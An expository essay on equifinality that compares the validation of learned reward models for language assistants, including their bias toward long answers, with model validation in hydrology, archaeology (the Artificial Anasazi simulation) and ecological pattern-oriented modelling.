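# Equifinality and the validation of learned models of human values

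## Patterns, mechanisms and rewards learned from human choices

Equifinality means that different mechanisms, or one mechanism with different parameter settings, can produce the same observed outcome. A mechanism here is whatever process generates the observations. Ecologists and hydrologists encounter equifinality when a simulated forest or river matches the field measurements even though the simulated process differs from the real one. Researchers who try to learn what people value from their choices have a similar problem, because they see only the choice and must guess at the process behind it, and usually more than one guess fits.

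AI developers routinely guess what people value from the choices they make. To make a chat assistant more helpful, they show people two answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. Then they train a neural network, called a reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores. Suppose that two reward models agree with the same thousand human comparisons, but one gives high scores to answers that help the person who asked, and the other gives high scores to long answers. In all thousand pairs, the more helpful answer was also the longer one, so developers can't use these comparisons to tell the models apart. They could do so by asking people to compare a short, complete answer with a long, padded one.

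Real comparisons are less lopsided than that, but length alone still predicts a surprising share of them. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested the crude rule of always picking the longer answer on three collections of preference data. The rule agreed with 55.7% of the preferences in WebGPT, where people had compared long answers to general questions, 59.6% in a set of technical answers from Stack Exchange, where upvotes stand in for preferences, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of dialogues with machine-generated preferences. Reward models trained on the same data reached 61.5%, 70% and 80%. On WebGPT, then, a reward model built on a seven-billion-parameter language model beat the length rule by less than six percentage points. Its scores also rose with length. Within sets of eight answers to the same question, the correlation averaged 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect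 straight-line relation.

Newer reward models still show the problem. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested five of them on pairs in which people had not preferred the longer, more heavily formatted answer. On average, the models agreed with people's choices in 32.8% of these pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Some of that shortfall may be noise. Longer answers are often better, so these pairs will include many careless votes, and a reward that tracked helpfulness perfectly would disagree with those too. But when Liu and colleagues edited the weakest of the five models to reduce its dependence on surface features, its agreement on these pairs rose from 20.3% to 56.1%, which suggests that style had determined many of its choices.

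Length has less influence on some reward models than on others. *PIKA* (2025), which presents a synthetic training dataset, includes a check on 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The reward model gave its highest score to the longest candidate for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance, and the correlation between length and score was a mild 0.31. The influence of length evidently varies with the model and the data, and it can't be determined from how often the model agrees with people.

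### Where the word comes from

The idea of equifinality began with experiments on sea urchins. In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a dividing sea-urchin egg and found that each grew into a whole larva, an experiment that *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy* places at the start of his career. *General System Theory* (von Bertalanffy, 1968) notes that a normal sea urchin can develop from a complete egg, from either half of a divided egg, or from two whole eggs fused together. Driesch thought that no physical process could do this and concluded that a soul-like factor must steer development towards its goal, a doctrine known as vitalism. Von Bertalanffy, a biologist and the founder of general system theory, offered a physical explanation. In a closed system, one isolated from its surroundings, the starting conditions determine the final state, so a different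 start gives a different end. Organisms are open systems, which exchange matter with their surroundings, and an open system that settles into a steady state can reach it from many starting points. According to *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Driesch mistook the physics of closed systems for the whole of physics.

Students of landforms adopted the word equifinality for hills and valleys that look alike but have different histories. The hydrologist Keith Beven brought it into environmental modelling in 1993. Von Bertalanffy had used it to describe organisms, but Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, uses it mainly to describe models. Many combinations of parameters, and sometimes quite different model structures, fit the same measurements of a river about equally well. Beven attributes this partly to models having more parameters than the measurements can determine.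 The water takes a particular route to the outlet, and the ambiguity is in the modeller's choice among descriptions. Khatami, Peel and colleagues, in *Equifinality and process-based modelling*, found that hydrologists use the term widely but often inconsistently, so it is useful to specify which sense is meant. Beven's sense is the relevant one for learned rewards, because each person who preferred the longer answer did so for some reason, but the record of the choice is compatible with several reasons.

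### A small simulation

Much of the practical experience with equifinality comes from agent-based models, which are simulations where the rules that individual agents follow produce patterns across the whole system. The agents can be animals, households or plants. A pattern is any regularity in the observations that carries information about the mechanism behind it.

Gallagher, Chudzinska and colleagues, in *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling*, use the example of self-thinning in plants. Seedlings come up at random positions and compete for light, water and nutrients. Some die, and the survivors grow larger. Ecologists observe two patterns. Average plant mass rises as density falls, along a line with a characteristic slope, and the plants' spacing changes from random to regular.

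A modeller could simulate this by giving every plant a position, letting tall plants shade their shorter neighbours, and having the most shaded plants die. One unknown is how far a plant's shade reaches, so the modeller adjusts that distance until the simulated line has the measured slope. Adjusting a model until its output matches data is called calibration. Validation tests whether the model is adequate for a stated use, with evidence that was not used in calibration. Here the modeller can use the spacing between plants as that evidence. The program has no rule that specifies regular spacing, so if it appears anyway, that is some evidence that the model's competition resembles competition between real plants.

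A modeller could instead write the measured relation between density and average mass straight into the program and delete plants at random to maintain it. This model would match the measured line exactly because the line was built in, but it would get the spacing wrong because random deletion leaves a random arrangement. Gallagher and colleagues warn against imposing the relation in this way and ask that a model reproduce patterns "for the right reasons", meaning through the processes that form them in nature. A forester who wants to know how a stand will respond if half the trees are cut down in strips needs the shading model, or something like it. The model with the built-in relation is good enough for predicting average mass at an ordinary density, which is why validation always refers to a particular use.

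Passing the spacing test does not show that the shading model is correct either. Competition for water between neighbouring roots could also thin a stand into regular spacing, and if it did, a drought would affect the real plants in a way the model does not predict.

### Rewards, policies and two ways of learning

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or step, and the aim is to maximise the total. A policy is a rule or trained system that selects actions in each situation. For a chat assistant, the policy is the language model that writes the answers, and the reward function scores them. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers infer a reward function, called a learned reward, from human behaviour.

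In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher observes demonstrations of a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible. Suppose a driver takes a free road that needs 30 minutes when a toll road would need 20 minutes and cost £3. If she weighed the two options and chose the better one, then ten minutes of her time are worth less than £3 to her. But she might have made the same trip out of habit, or because she had never heard of the toll road, and then it would not show that she values her time this way.

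The other source is comparisons, which is how developers train most reward models for language. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes, is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

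Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score increases relative to B's. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the formula.

A reward that measures helpfulness might give answer A a score of 4 and answer B a score of 3. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of people will prefer A. A second reward might give one point per hundred words. If A has 300 words and B has 200, the gap is also 1 and the prediction is the same. If 73% of people do prefer A, both rewards fit perfectly. Their predictions differ when the longer answer is padded. If the 300-word answer has a helpfulness of 3 and the 200-word answer has a helpfulness of 4, the helpfulness reward predicts that 27% of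 people will prefer the longer answer, while the length reward still predicts 73%.

Developers usually report a reward model's fit as its preference accuracy, the share of human comparisons in which the model scores the answer people preferred higher than the alternative. This measure is coarser than the formula allows because it depends only on which answer scores higher, regardless of the margin. A score difference of 0.1 (a predicted share of 52%) counts as much as a difference of 5 (over 99%).

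### The learned reward is not the policy

In a sentence such as "the model prefers long answers", "the model" can mean the learned reward model, which scores existing text, or the policy, which writes new text after further training that pushes it towards high scores. The reward model can also be used as a judge without training a policy, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) treats scoring for training and direct evaluation as two separate purposes of reward models. Evidence about the reward model is not automatically evidence about the policy, or vice versa.

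Rewards that look the same can train different policies. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that this can happen even when two reward models rank every pair of answers identically. The reason is that policy training responds to the size of the leads. In the standard set-up, training rewards high scores and penalises the policy for drifting away from the language model it started from. The best policy under those terms gives each answer a probability proportional to

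(starting probability) × exp(r / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model can give only two answers, each half the time, and β is 1. A reward that puts A ahead of B by 1 produces a policy that gives answer A 73% of the time. One that puts A ahead by 5 produces a policy that gives it more than 99% of the time. Both rewards have the same preference accuracy.

Very different rewards can also train policies that look about equally good. Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length and peaked at a preset target. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and they may favor longer answers, but such a bias cannot fully explain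 the result. Singhal and colleagues also drew eight answers at a time from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these answers were longer than the length-trained policy's (141 tokens on average against 118, a token being a word or part of one), yet they won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the policy lengthen its answers in sensible ways, such as by adding description. An improved policy is weak evidence that its reward captured what people value, since the length reward here contained no information about an answer's content.

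An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how a flaw in the reward reaches the policy. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the weakest of their five reward models. Its answers grew from an average of 274 words to 331, but their quality grade, given by another AI model on a scale of 1 to 10, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29. With the edited reward, the answers averaged 285 words and the grade was 4.53. For a second language model, the edit shortened the answers but did not improve their quality.

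### From simulation to reward learning

The parallel between the two fields can now be set out term by term.

| In simulation | In the plant example | In reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| System | A stand of plants | People |
| Patterns | The mass-density line, the spacing | People's choices |
| Mechanism | Competition between neighbours | What people value, together with how they choose |
| Model | The shading model | The learned reward, with an assumption about how people choose |
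| Calibration | Adjusting the reach of the shade | Training on demonstrations or comparisons |
| Fit | Match to the measured line | Preference accuracy |
| Validation | Checking the spacing | Evidence that training did not use |

The mechanism row covers both a person's reward function and what researchers call a planner, the process, rational or biased, that turns the reward function into choices. The driver who had never heard of the toll road and the driver who was saving £3 may have the same values, or they may value time differently to some degree, and we can't tell which without an assumption about the planner. The Bradley-Terry formula is one such assumption. Fitting a reward with it therefore produces a model of both parts of the mechanism, with the planner fixed in advance.

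This correspondence still needs to be tested, and there are reasons to doubt it. The ecologists who developed pattern-oriented modelling, the practice of checking simulations against several observed patterns, claimed that it applies widely. UFZ's *The world is not enough* (2005), a press release from their research centre in Leipzig, mentions financial markets, traffic and town planning, which are all systems of interacting agents. A reward model is a network that maps text to a number, not a simulation of such a system, and nobody designed its parts to represent parts of human judgement. It is also unclear whether people have a fixed mechanism to recover. Plants compete for light whether or not an ecologist is watching, but a person asked to compare two answers may form a preference on the spot.

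Errors in the two kinds of model also have different effects. A forester can discount a strange result from a simulation, but a policy in training moves towards whatever the learned reward scores highly, including answers unlike any that people compared. A flaw that hardly affects preference accuracy can therefore end up shaping most of what the policy writes. If anything, this is a reason for stricter tests than ecologists need. The comparison with ecology is useful if tests modelled on ecologists' tests can identify, before any policy training, which rewards will produce bad policies, and can do so better than preference accuracy does.

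## Why a good fit does not confirm a mechanism

Around 1990 the United States was considering whether to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The case for the site's safety relied on computer models of water moving through rock, and officials wanted those models validated. The International Atomic Energy Agency defined a validated model as one that represents well the processes that occur in the real system. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, argued that nobody could show a groundwater model met this standard, because tests can expose a faulty model but can't prove one right. Their case histories from South Dakota, New Mexico and California showed that calibration had produced non-unique solutions. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*,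 extended the argument to simulations of other natural systems.

### The argument step by step

A correct model would match the measurements, but it does not follow that a model that matches them is correct. That inference is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which is to infer P from "if P, then Q" and Q. Suppose someone promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A friend who finds her at home revising cannot conclude that it is raining, because she may have decided to work even though it is sunny.

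Equifinality is common, so several models can usually produce the same match to the data, and a good match does not show which of them has the right mechanism. Oreskes and colleagues call this non-uniqueness, and philosophers call it underdetermination. The modeller then has to choose between the models on grounds such as simplicity or elegance.

Third, a wrong model can fit the data because its errors cancel. Every simulation needs assumptions besides its main hypothesis, and if two of them are false, their effects on the output can offset each other. For example, the slope of the water table depends on the amount of water flowing through the rock divided by how easily the rock lets water through. A groundwater model that sets both at half their true values will still match the measured water levels. But its water moves at half the real speed, so a pollutant that will reach a well in 100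 years takes 200 years in the model.

Hydrologists know the water levels fairly well but the properties of the rock poorly, so they calibrate the model by adjusting its rock properties, usually until it reproduces the measured levels. To guard against fooling themselves, some divide the measurements in two, calibrate the model on the first part and test it on the second. If the results agree, they call the model verified.

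Oreskes and colleagues object that a model's results seldom match the second part of the data at first. The modeller almost always has to adjust the parameters again until they do, which makes the second step "merely a part of the calibration". Both parts of the data have then shaped the model, and no measurements remain to test it. The first comparison with the second part was a real test, and the model failed it. They suggest the phrase "forced empirical adequacy" for such models, because the modeller made them agree with the observations.

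Calibrated groundwater models have a poor record of prediction. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared such models' forecasts with what had happened years later. None of the models had predicted accurately. Some had the wrong picture of the underground system, and in other cases conditions changed in ways the modellers had not foreseen.

### The same argument in terms of odds

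Logic alone treats a match as proving a model or proving nothing, but evidence usually does something in between. Bayes' rule describes how much. For two rival models,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how much more credible one model is than the other before we see the data. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under the first model divided by their probability under the second. If the models are equifinal, meaning that they predict the data equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

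Suppose a developer is comparing the helpfulness reward and the length reward from the previous section, and initially thinks the helpfulness reward is four times as likely to be right. In every pair of answers she has collected, the longer answer is also the more helpful one, and both rewards predict that 73% of people will choose it. People choose it in 730 of 1,000 comparisons. Both rewards give this result the same probability, so the odds are still 4 to 1, and a million more comparisons of this kind would not change them.

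The record does count against other models. Either reward makes 730 votes out of 1,000 for the longer answer more than 10^47 times as probable as they would be if people chose by tossing a coin. Testing fit is therefore useful for eliminating models that fit badly, but it can't rank the ones that are left.

Now the developer collects ten pairs in which the longer answer is padded and the shorter one is more helpful. The helpfulness reward predicts that 73% of people will choose the shorter answer, and the length reward predicts 27%. Each vote for the shorter answer multiplies the odds in favor of the helpfulness reward by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each vote for the longer one divides them by the same amount. If seven of the ten votes go to the shorter answer, the odds are multiplied by a net factor of 2.7⁴, or about 53, and rise from 4:1 to about 210:1.

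In practice, rival rewards seldom make identical predictions. If one reward predicts that people will choose the longer answer 62% of the time and the other predicts 60%, and people choose it 62% of the time, then 1,000 comparisons multiply the odds in favor of the first reward by about 2.3. Ten well-chosen pairs gave a factor more than twenty times as large. The odds of 210 to 1 also compare only the two rewards the developer thought of. A reward for sounding confident might predict the padded pairs just as well as the helpfulness reward does, and the calculation would not show this.

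Bayes' rule also explains why a match obtained by retuning is such weak evidence for a model's mechanism. If a model is flexible enough that someone can adjust it until it fits, it was nearly certain to fit whether its mechanism was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1.

### Held-back data and new kinds of evidence

Testing a model once on held-back data, and never retuning it afterwards, is much more useful for detecting overfitting than for finding out whether the mechanism is right. A model with many parameters can memorise chance patterns in the data it was fitted to, and it will then do badly on data it has not seen.

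Suppose the developer had set aside 200 of her 1,000 comparisons and tested both rewards on them once, without retuning either. The 200 pairs come from the same collection as the other 800, so the longer answer is also the more helpful one in all of them. Both rewards pass, so the likelihood ratio is still 1. The preference accuracy developers report on held-back comparisons has the same limitation.

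Evidence is of a new kind if the rival models make different predictions about it. A measurement of how fast the water moves would distinguish the two groundwater models, whereas water levels from another hundred wells would not, because both models match those too. The padded pairs distinguish the rewards in the same way. A modeller therefore has to know, at least roughly, what the rival models are before deciding what to measure.

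### The Artificial Anasazi

A well-known simulation in archaeology shows how hard it can be to confirm a mechanism in practice. Long House Valley in northeastern Arizona covers 96 square kilometres. The Kayenta Anasazi, ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples, farmed maize there until they abandoned it in about 1300. Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, in *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (2002), tried to reproduce this history from the decisions of individual households.

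The model started from a reconstruction of how much maize each hectare could have produced in each year, based on tree rings, pollen and sediments. Simulated households of five people lived on this landscape, and each person needed 160 kg of maize a year. When a household's stored grain and expected harvest would not last the coming year, it looked for unused land that could feed it and took the closest plot. If there was none, it left the valley. Each household also chose a place to live near its field and water, on land less productive than the field.

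An earlier version of the model had produced roughly the right rise and fall but far too many people, and every attempt to lower the population by changing the households made it collapse too soon. For the 2002 version, Axtell and colleagues let households differ in the age at which their fertility ended, the age at which they died and their yearly chance of splitting in two. The model drew each household's values from three ranges, whose endpoints gave six adjustable parameters. The average harvest and its variance brought the total to eight. A systematic search then found the parameter values that brought the total number of households closest to the archaeologists' estimates.

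The simulated population followed the historical one closely from about 800 to 1300. It was somewhat too low for the first two centuries and too high at the peak just after 1100, and it did not die out after 1300. Axtell and colleagues concluded that their purely environmental account "goes a long way toward explaining this history". They inferred from the households remaining at the end that social pressures, which the model lacks, had made the real inhabitants leave. They may be right, but maize yields set too high for those decades would leave the same extra households, so the household counts are consistent with both explanations.

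The map of settlements looks like better evidence, because the search used only the total number of households, not their locations. Axtell and colleagues showed the simulated and historical maps together for comparison by eye. The match varied from year to year. In the map for 1125, which they considered typical, the simulated settlements cluster along the boundaries between land zones, as the real ones did. Over the centuries, the population moves north in both the simulation and the historical record.

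This is the kind of test needed, given the argument about calibration, but the map is a less independent check than it seems. The model's rules require a household to live close to its field and in a less productive zone than the field, so households will tend to settle near zone boundaries even if the rest of the model is wrong. The reconstructed landscape may also explain much of the move north, since in the later, poorer period the land that could still support people lay mainly in the north of the valley.

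### What produced the match

In *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, Janssen (2009) rebuilt the model and tested how much of its fit came from the households' behaviour. He compared it with a second model in which nobody is born, moves or dies, and the population always equals the valley's carrying capacity. Carrying capacity is the number of plots that yield enough food for one household in a given year. Janssen found that the original model's fit depended on the two parameters that adjust carrying capacity (the average harvest and its variance), and that household behaviour improved the fit only modestly.

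The fitted values point the same way. Where two entries appear for the 2002 model, they come from different measures of fit.

| Parameter | Earlier version | 2002 model | Janssen's replication | Capacity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harvest (multiplier) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 or 0.56 |
| Harvest variance | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Age at which a household dies | 30 | 30–36 or 25–38 | 38 | none |
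| Age at which fertility ends | 30 | 30–32 or 30–38 | 34 | none |
| Yearly chance of splitting | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.155 | none |

The best range for the chance of splitting, averaged over 15 runs, had zero width, so every household had the same chance, even though Axtell and colleagues had credited the model's accuracy to differences among households. The big changes from the earlier version were in the harvest. By one of the two measures of fit, the best harvest values for the model without any behaviour were the same as those for Janssen's full replication.

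The yields listed in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* show why the multiplier and the harvest variance matter so much. In a year of normal moisture, average soil in the north of the valley produces 821 kg of maize per plot, and a household needs 800 kg. With a multiplier of 0.56, the same plot produces 460 kg, so only soil at least 1.74 times as good as the average can feed a household. If soil quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation equal to the harvest variance, practically no plots are good enough at a variance of 0.1, and about 3% are at 0.4. The two parameters therefore set the size of the population, while the climate record causes most of its rises and falls.

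A count of plots thus fit the data almost as well as a simulation of a society. As with the length rule in the previous section, the simulation's fit looked impressive until somebody checked how well a model without the supposed mechanism fit the same data.

In 2010, Forrest Stonedahl and Uri Wilensky searched the model's parameters more widely with a genetic algorithm, which generates new candidates from the most successful ones. They looked for the settings that matched the record best and for nearby settings that matched it worst. Changing several parameters together by no more than 10% could produce a drastically different history. Their best settings also show how an error in one parameter could cancel an error in another. Janssen kept the need for maize at 160 kg a person and arrived at a harvest multiplier of 0.56, while Stonedahl's calibration had a need of 185 kg and a multiplier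 of 0.64. The ratio of need to multiplier is almost the same (286 and 289), and it largely determines whether a household goes hungry. The household counts can therefore constrain the ratio fairly well, but they provide little evidence of how much the Anasazi ate.

None of these searches changed the rules for choosing land. *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior* (Gunaratne and Garibay, 2020) used a program to rewrite the rule by which a household picks its next field. In 15 of 20 searches, the winning rule had an error below 733.6, the lowest anyone had achieved by calibrating the original model. Those 15 winners included 12 different rules. One sent households to the best soil (an error of 706), another to a different zone of the valley (715), and a third to the farthest available plot (728), the reverse of the original rule.

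Gunaratne and Garibay conclude that their results falsify the assumption that households simply took the nearest plot. They have some grounds for this, because when they ran the original rule and three rules based on soil quality 100 times each, with slightly varied parameters, the new rules had significantly lower errors. But the rule of moving to another zone won four of the 20 searches, with errors ranging from 715 to 753. Chance and small parameter changes made more difference than the gap between the best-soil rule and the farthest-plot rule. Gunaratne and Garibay also did not test where the simulated households settled. Households that always move to the farthest plot should produce a different settlement map from households that move to the nearest, so comparing maps might help distinguish rules that can't be told apart by the counts.

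### Confirmation by degrees

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff had already argued in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* (2009) that reproducing the valley's history gives little support to the model's rules for households, because indefinitely many other rules would reproduce it about as well. He contrasted the model with simulations of car crashes. Engineers can use those to explain why a windshield broke, because they have measured the car's materials and have independent evidence for the laws of motion. Nobody can observe the Anasazi choosing fields, and studies of other farming societies may not apply to them.

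Joshua Epstein, who helped build the Anasazi model, accepts part of this. In *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023), he holds that a simulation must be able to generate a pattern in order to explain it, but that generating it only makes the simulation a candidate. To choose between several candidates, researchers have to collect new data about individuals or design experiments. Grüne-Yanoff doubts that experiments could do this for the Anasazi. Researchers who study learned rewards are in a better position, since the people whose choices they model are alive and can answer further questions. But they still face Grüne-Yanoff's other worry, that people may choose differently outside the experiment.

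The usual reply to Oreskes and colleagues is that science never offered proof. Affirming the consequent is a deductive fallacy, but a successful prediction can still make a theory more probable. If the fallacy were a reason to reject simulations, it would also be a reason to reject every other scientific theory. Oreskes and colleagues agree with much of this. They hold that confirmation is a matter of degree, and that a model becomes more credible as confirming observations grow in number and diversity. They even recommend testing a model under conditions that seem irrelevant to its intended use, which other researchers had called a waste of resources.

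The odds calculation shows why the variety of tests matters more than their number. Rival models that make the same predictions about one kind of observation may well make different predictions about another, so each new kind of test might distinguish between them, whereas repeating the old kind would not. Ecologists apply this principle in pattern-oriented modelling.

The part of the 1994 argument that survives is narrower than its claim that validation is impossible, but it still rules out much common practice. A match to the calibration data is not evidence for one mechanism over another that matches equally well. Holding data back does not change this if the rival mechanisms give the same predictions for the held-back data, or if the modeller retunes after seeing them. A match under past conditions also does not guarantee one under new conditions, where errors that used to cancel may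 no longer do so.

Oreskes and colleagues would also object to defining validation as adequacy for a stated use. Scientists working on the Yucca Mountain models had proposed a similar definition, in which the use was showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected that a model can be adequate for showing compliance while the regulations themselves are inadequate. The same objection applies to a reward model that adequately predicts which answer people will click on, if the developer wanted to know which answer would help them.

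## Using several patterns to reject wrong mechanisms

A wrong mechanism may reproduce one pattern by luck, but is less likely to reproduce five patterns of different kinds. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) turned this idea into a general strategy called pattern-oriented modelling. The modeller collects several patterns, preferably at different scales (for example, the movements of single animals and the size of the whole population), and rejects any version of the model that can't reproduce all of them. Modellers also use the patterns to decide what to put into a model, which theory of individual behaviour to adopt and which parameter values to keep.

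A model of beech forests shows how patterns can determine a model's structure. *Reconstructing spatiotemporal dynamics of Central European natural beech forests* (Grimm, Rademacher and colleagues, 2004) starts from two patterns in the remnants of these forests. The forest is a mosaic of patches averaging 0.3 hectares, and each patch cycles through three stages, which differ in how much of the foliage is near the ground and how much is in the canopy.

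A modeller could produce the mosaic by making patches switch stages on a timetable. Earlier beech models did roughly this, according to *ODD Description of the BEFORE Beech Forest Model* (Railsback and Grimm, 2011). But the stages differ vertically, so a model needs trees of different heights to explain them. The new model, BEFORE, divides the forest into squares 14 metres across and sorts the trees in each into four height classes. Trees under a closed canopy get little light. When an old tree dies or a storm knocks it over, the trees below grow into the gap, and slanting light reaches the neighbouring squares too. The stages result from this growth, not from a programmed timetable.

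### Eleven rules for a school of fish

Modellers choose between theories of behaviour by putting each one into an otherwise identical simulation and dropping those that fail. The biophysicist John Platt recommended this method to all the sciences in 1964, under the name strong inference. A scientist writes down several hypotheses, looks for an observation that they predict differently, discards the hypotheses that the observation contradicts, and repeats the process with the rest.

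Grimm and colleagues illustrate the use of several patterns with a study of fish schools by Andreas Huth and Christian Wissel. Fish in a school stay close together and swim in nearly the same direction without a leader. Huth and Wissel simulated eleven rules for how a fish responds to its neighbours, such as averaging the movements of several of them or following only one. All eleven rules gave realistic distances between each fish and its nearest neighbour, so this measure could not distinguish between them.

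Polarisation was more useful. It is the average angle between each fish's direction and the direction of the whole school, so it is 0° when all the fish swim in parallel and about 90° when they head in random directions. It eliminated two of the rules because they produced schools that were too disorderly.

Nine of the eleven rules survived. If all eleven had been equally credible at the start, the probability of each survivor would have risen only from 9% to 11%. *Order and flexibility in the motion of fish schools* (2002) describes another simulation, in which schools were more orderly when each fish responded to more neighbours, so polarisation does provide evidence about how many neighbours influence a fish. Separating the nine rules would take another pattern for which they make different predictions, perhaps how quickly a turn spreads through the school.

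### Three theories of where a trout feeds

Railsback and Harvey (2002), in *Analysis of habitat-selection rules using an individual-based model*, made more progress with six patterns. They simulated trout in a 184-metre stretch of a Californian creek. Faster water carries more food past a fish but takes more effort to swim in. Deeper water hides adult trout from birds and other land predators. Each day, every simulated fish moved to the place within reach that its habitat-selection rule scored highest, and larger fish ate first.

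Under one rule, a trout maximised its growth that day. Under another, it maximised its chance of surviving the day's dangers. Under the last, it maximised a quantity called expected maturity:

expected maturity = (chance of escaping predators and other dangers for 90 days) × (chance of not starving for 90 days) × (fraction of breeding size reached by then)

The fish works this out by assuming that today's conditions will last for 90 days.

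Railsback and Harvey took the six patterns from earlier studies of real fish and decided in advance what would count as reproducing each. They had calibrated the full model only to give reasonable rates of growth and survival, so the patterns were new evidence.

| Pattern in real fish | Growth | Survival | Expected maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest fish takes the best feeding place, and the next largest replaces it | Yes | No | Yes |
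| Fish move to the edge of the stream in a flood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Young trout shift to faster water when a larger species competes with them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Young trout shift to shallower, faster water when predatory fish are present | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adults use faster water in warmer seasons | No | No | Yes |
| Fish accept more danger when food becomes scarce | No | No | Yes |

The last two patterns reveal most about the theories. Warm water raises every fish's energy needs wherever it feeds, and a food shortage reduces what every place offers. Neither change affects which place is best for growth or which is safest, so trout that followed the growth or survival rule had no reason to move. Their average water speed stayed at 45–46 cm per second in all four seasons under the growth rule and at 25 under the survival rule. Under expected maturity, it rose from 25 in winter to 31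 in late summer because the trout needed more food to avoid starving within 90 days. When Railsback and Harvey cut the food by two-thirds, the four largest of five trout immediately moved to the place with the most food, where the daily risk of death was twice as high.

Either of these patterns would have been enough to reject both simpler theories. The other four are still useful because a theory can fail a test due to other assumptions in the model. For example, the model lets fish compete for food but not for safety, so under the survival rule all the fish crowded into the single safest place and no feeding hierarchy formed. If hiding places had been limited, large fish might have displaced small ones under this rule too. The seasonal test also depends on an assumption, that warmth affects all parts of the stream alike. Faults in such assumptions are unlikely to explain all the failures,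 and the more varied the patterns are, the less likely this becomes.

Expected maturity, the winning theory, also benefited from a generous reading of one pattern. When predators were present, young trout following this rule moved to shallower water (from 35 cm deep to 27 on average), but their average water speed hardly changed (20.5 to 21 cm per second). Under the survival rule, the speed rose from 13 to 17. Railsback and Harvey point out that most of the shallow water in one of the original experiments was also fast, whereas their simulated stream also had slow shallows. This explanation is reasonable, but they would probably not have looked for one if the speed had risen. Counting this pattern as a failure would leave expected maturity with five of the six patterns, still ahead of the growth rule's three.

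### How weak patterns add up

The trout patterns are all imprecise, and most give only a direction, such as "faster in summer". Gallagher and colleagues call such patterns weak because many different mechanisms can produce them. The patterns they call strong clearly indicate a mechanism and usually include numbers. They hold that several weak patterns together can be at least as informative as one strong pattern.

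Modellers try many combinations of parameter values and keep those whose results fall close enough to every pattern. For example, Grimm and colleagues describe a simulation of brown bears spreading through Austria after a reintroduction programme. Field data left the parameters so uncertain that most of the model's predictions were uncertain too. The modellers compared the results of 557 parameter sets with five patterns in the known history of the population, and 10 sets came close enough to all five.

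Those 10 are 1.8% of the 557. If the five filters were independent and equally strict, each would pass a share p of the sets, with

p⁵ = 10/557, so p ≈ 0.45

The number of sets would then fall from 557 to about 249, 111, 50, 22 and 10. A filter that passes 45% of candidates is weak, but five of them together would remove more than 98%. By Bayes' rule, if the right parameters were certain to pass, each pass would multiply their odds against a randomly chosen rival by 2.2, and five passes would multiply them by 56.

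The calculation depends heavily on the patterns being independent. If all five measured the same thing, any one of them would have cut the 557 sets to 10, and the other four would have removed nothing more. We can tell how much a study's patterns overlap only from the pass rate of each pattern alone and of all of them together.

These rates come from a simulation of lynx looking for new territory in Germany, reported in *Patterns for parameters in simulation models* (Kramer-Schadt, Revilla and colleagues, 2007). The researchers had one position a day for each radio-tracked lynx and wanted to know how the animals moved in between. They tried four rules: moving at random, tending to keep the same direction, preferring suitable habitat, and preferring suitable habitat while tending to keep direction. The last column of the table shows the product of the four separate pass rates, which is the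 share expected to pass all four if the patterns were independent.

| Movement rule | Habitat use | Distance travelled | Stayed in known area | Daily steps | All four | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 59% | 3% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Keeps direction | 0% | 60% | 4% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Prefers habitat | 76% | 45% | 58% | 26% | 11% | 5% |
| Prefers habitat, keeps direction | 86% | 56% | 46% | 37% | 18% | 8% |

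For both rules that include habitat, about twice as many parameter sets passed all four tests as we would expect if the tests were independent. The patterns overlap, presumably because a lynx that stays in suitable habitat also tends to stay in the area where lynx live. The four tests together still rejected more sets than the strictest one alone, which would have let through 37% of the sets for the last rule.

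One pattern was enough to reject the two rules that don't include habitat. No parameter set for either rule made the simulated lynx spend enough time in suitable habitat. But this result is nearly built in, since the pattern is that lynx use suitable habitat and the surviving rules make them prefer it. The other three patterns are better evidence that the surviving rules describe lynx, because no rule specifies them directly.

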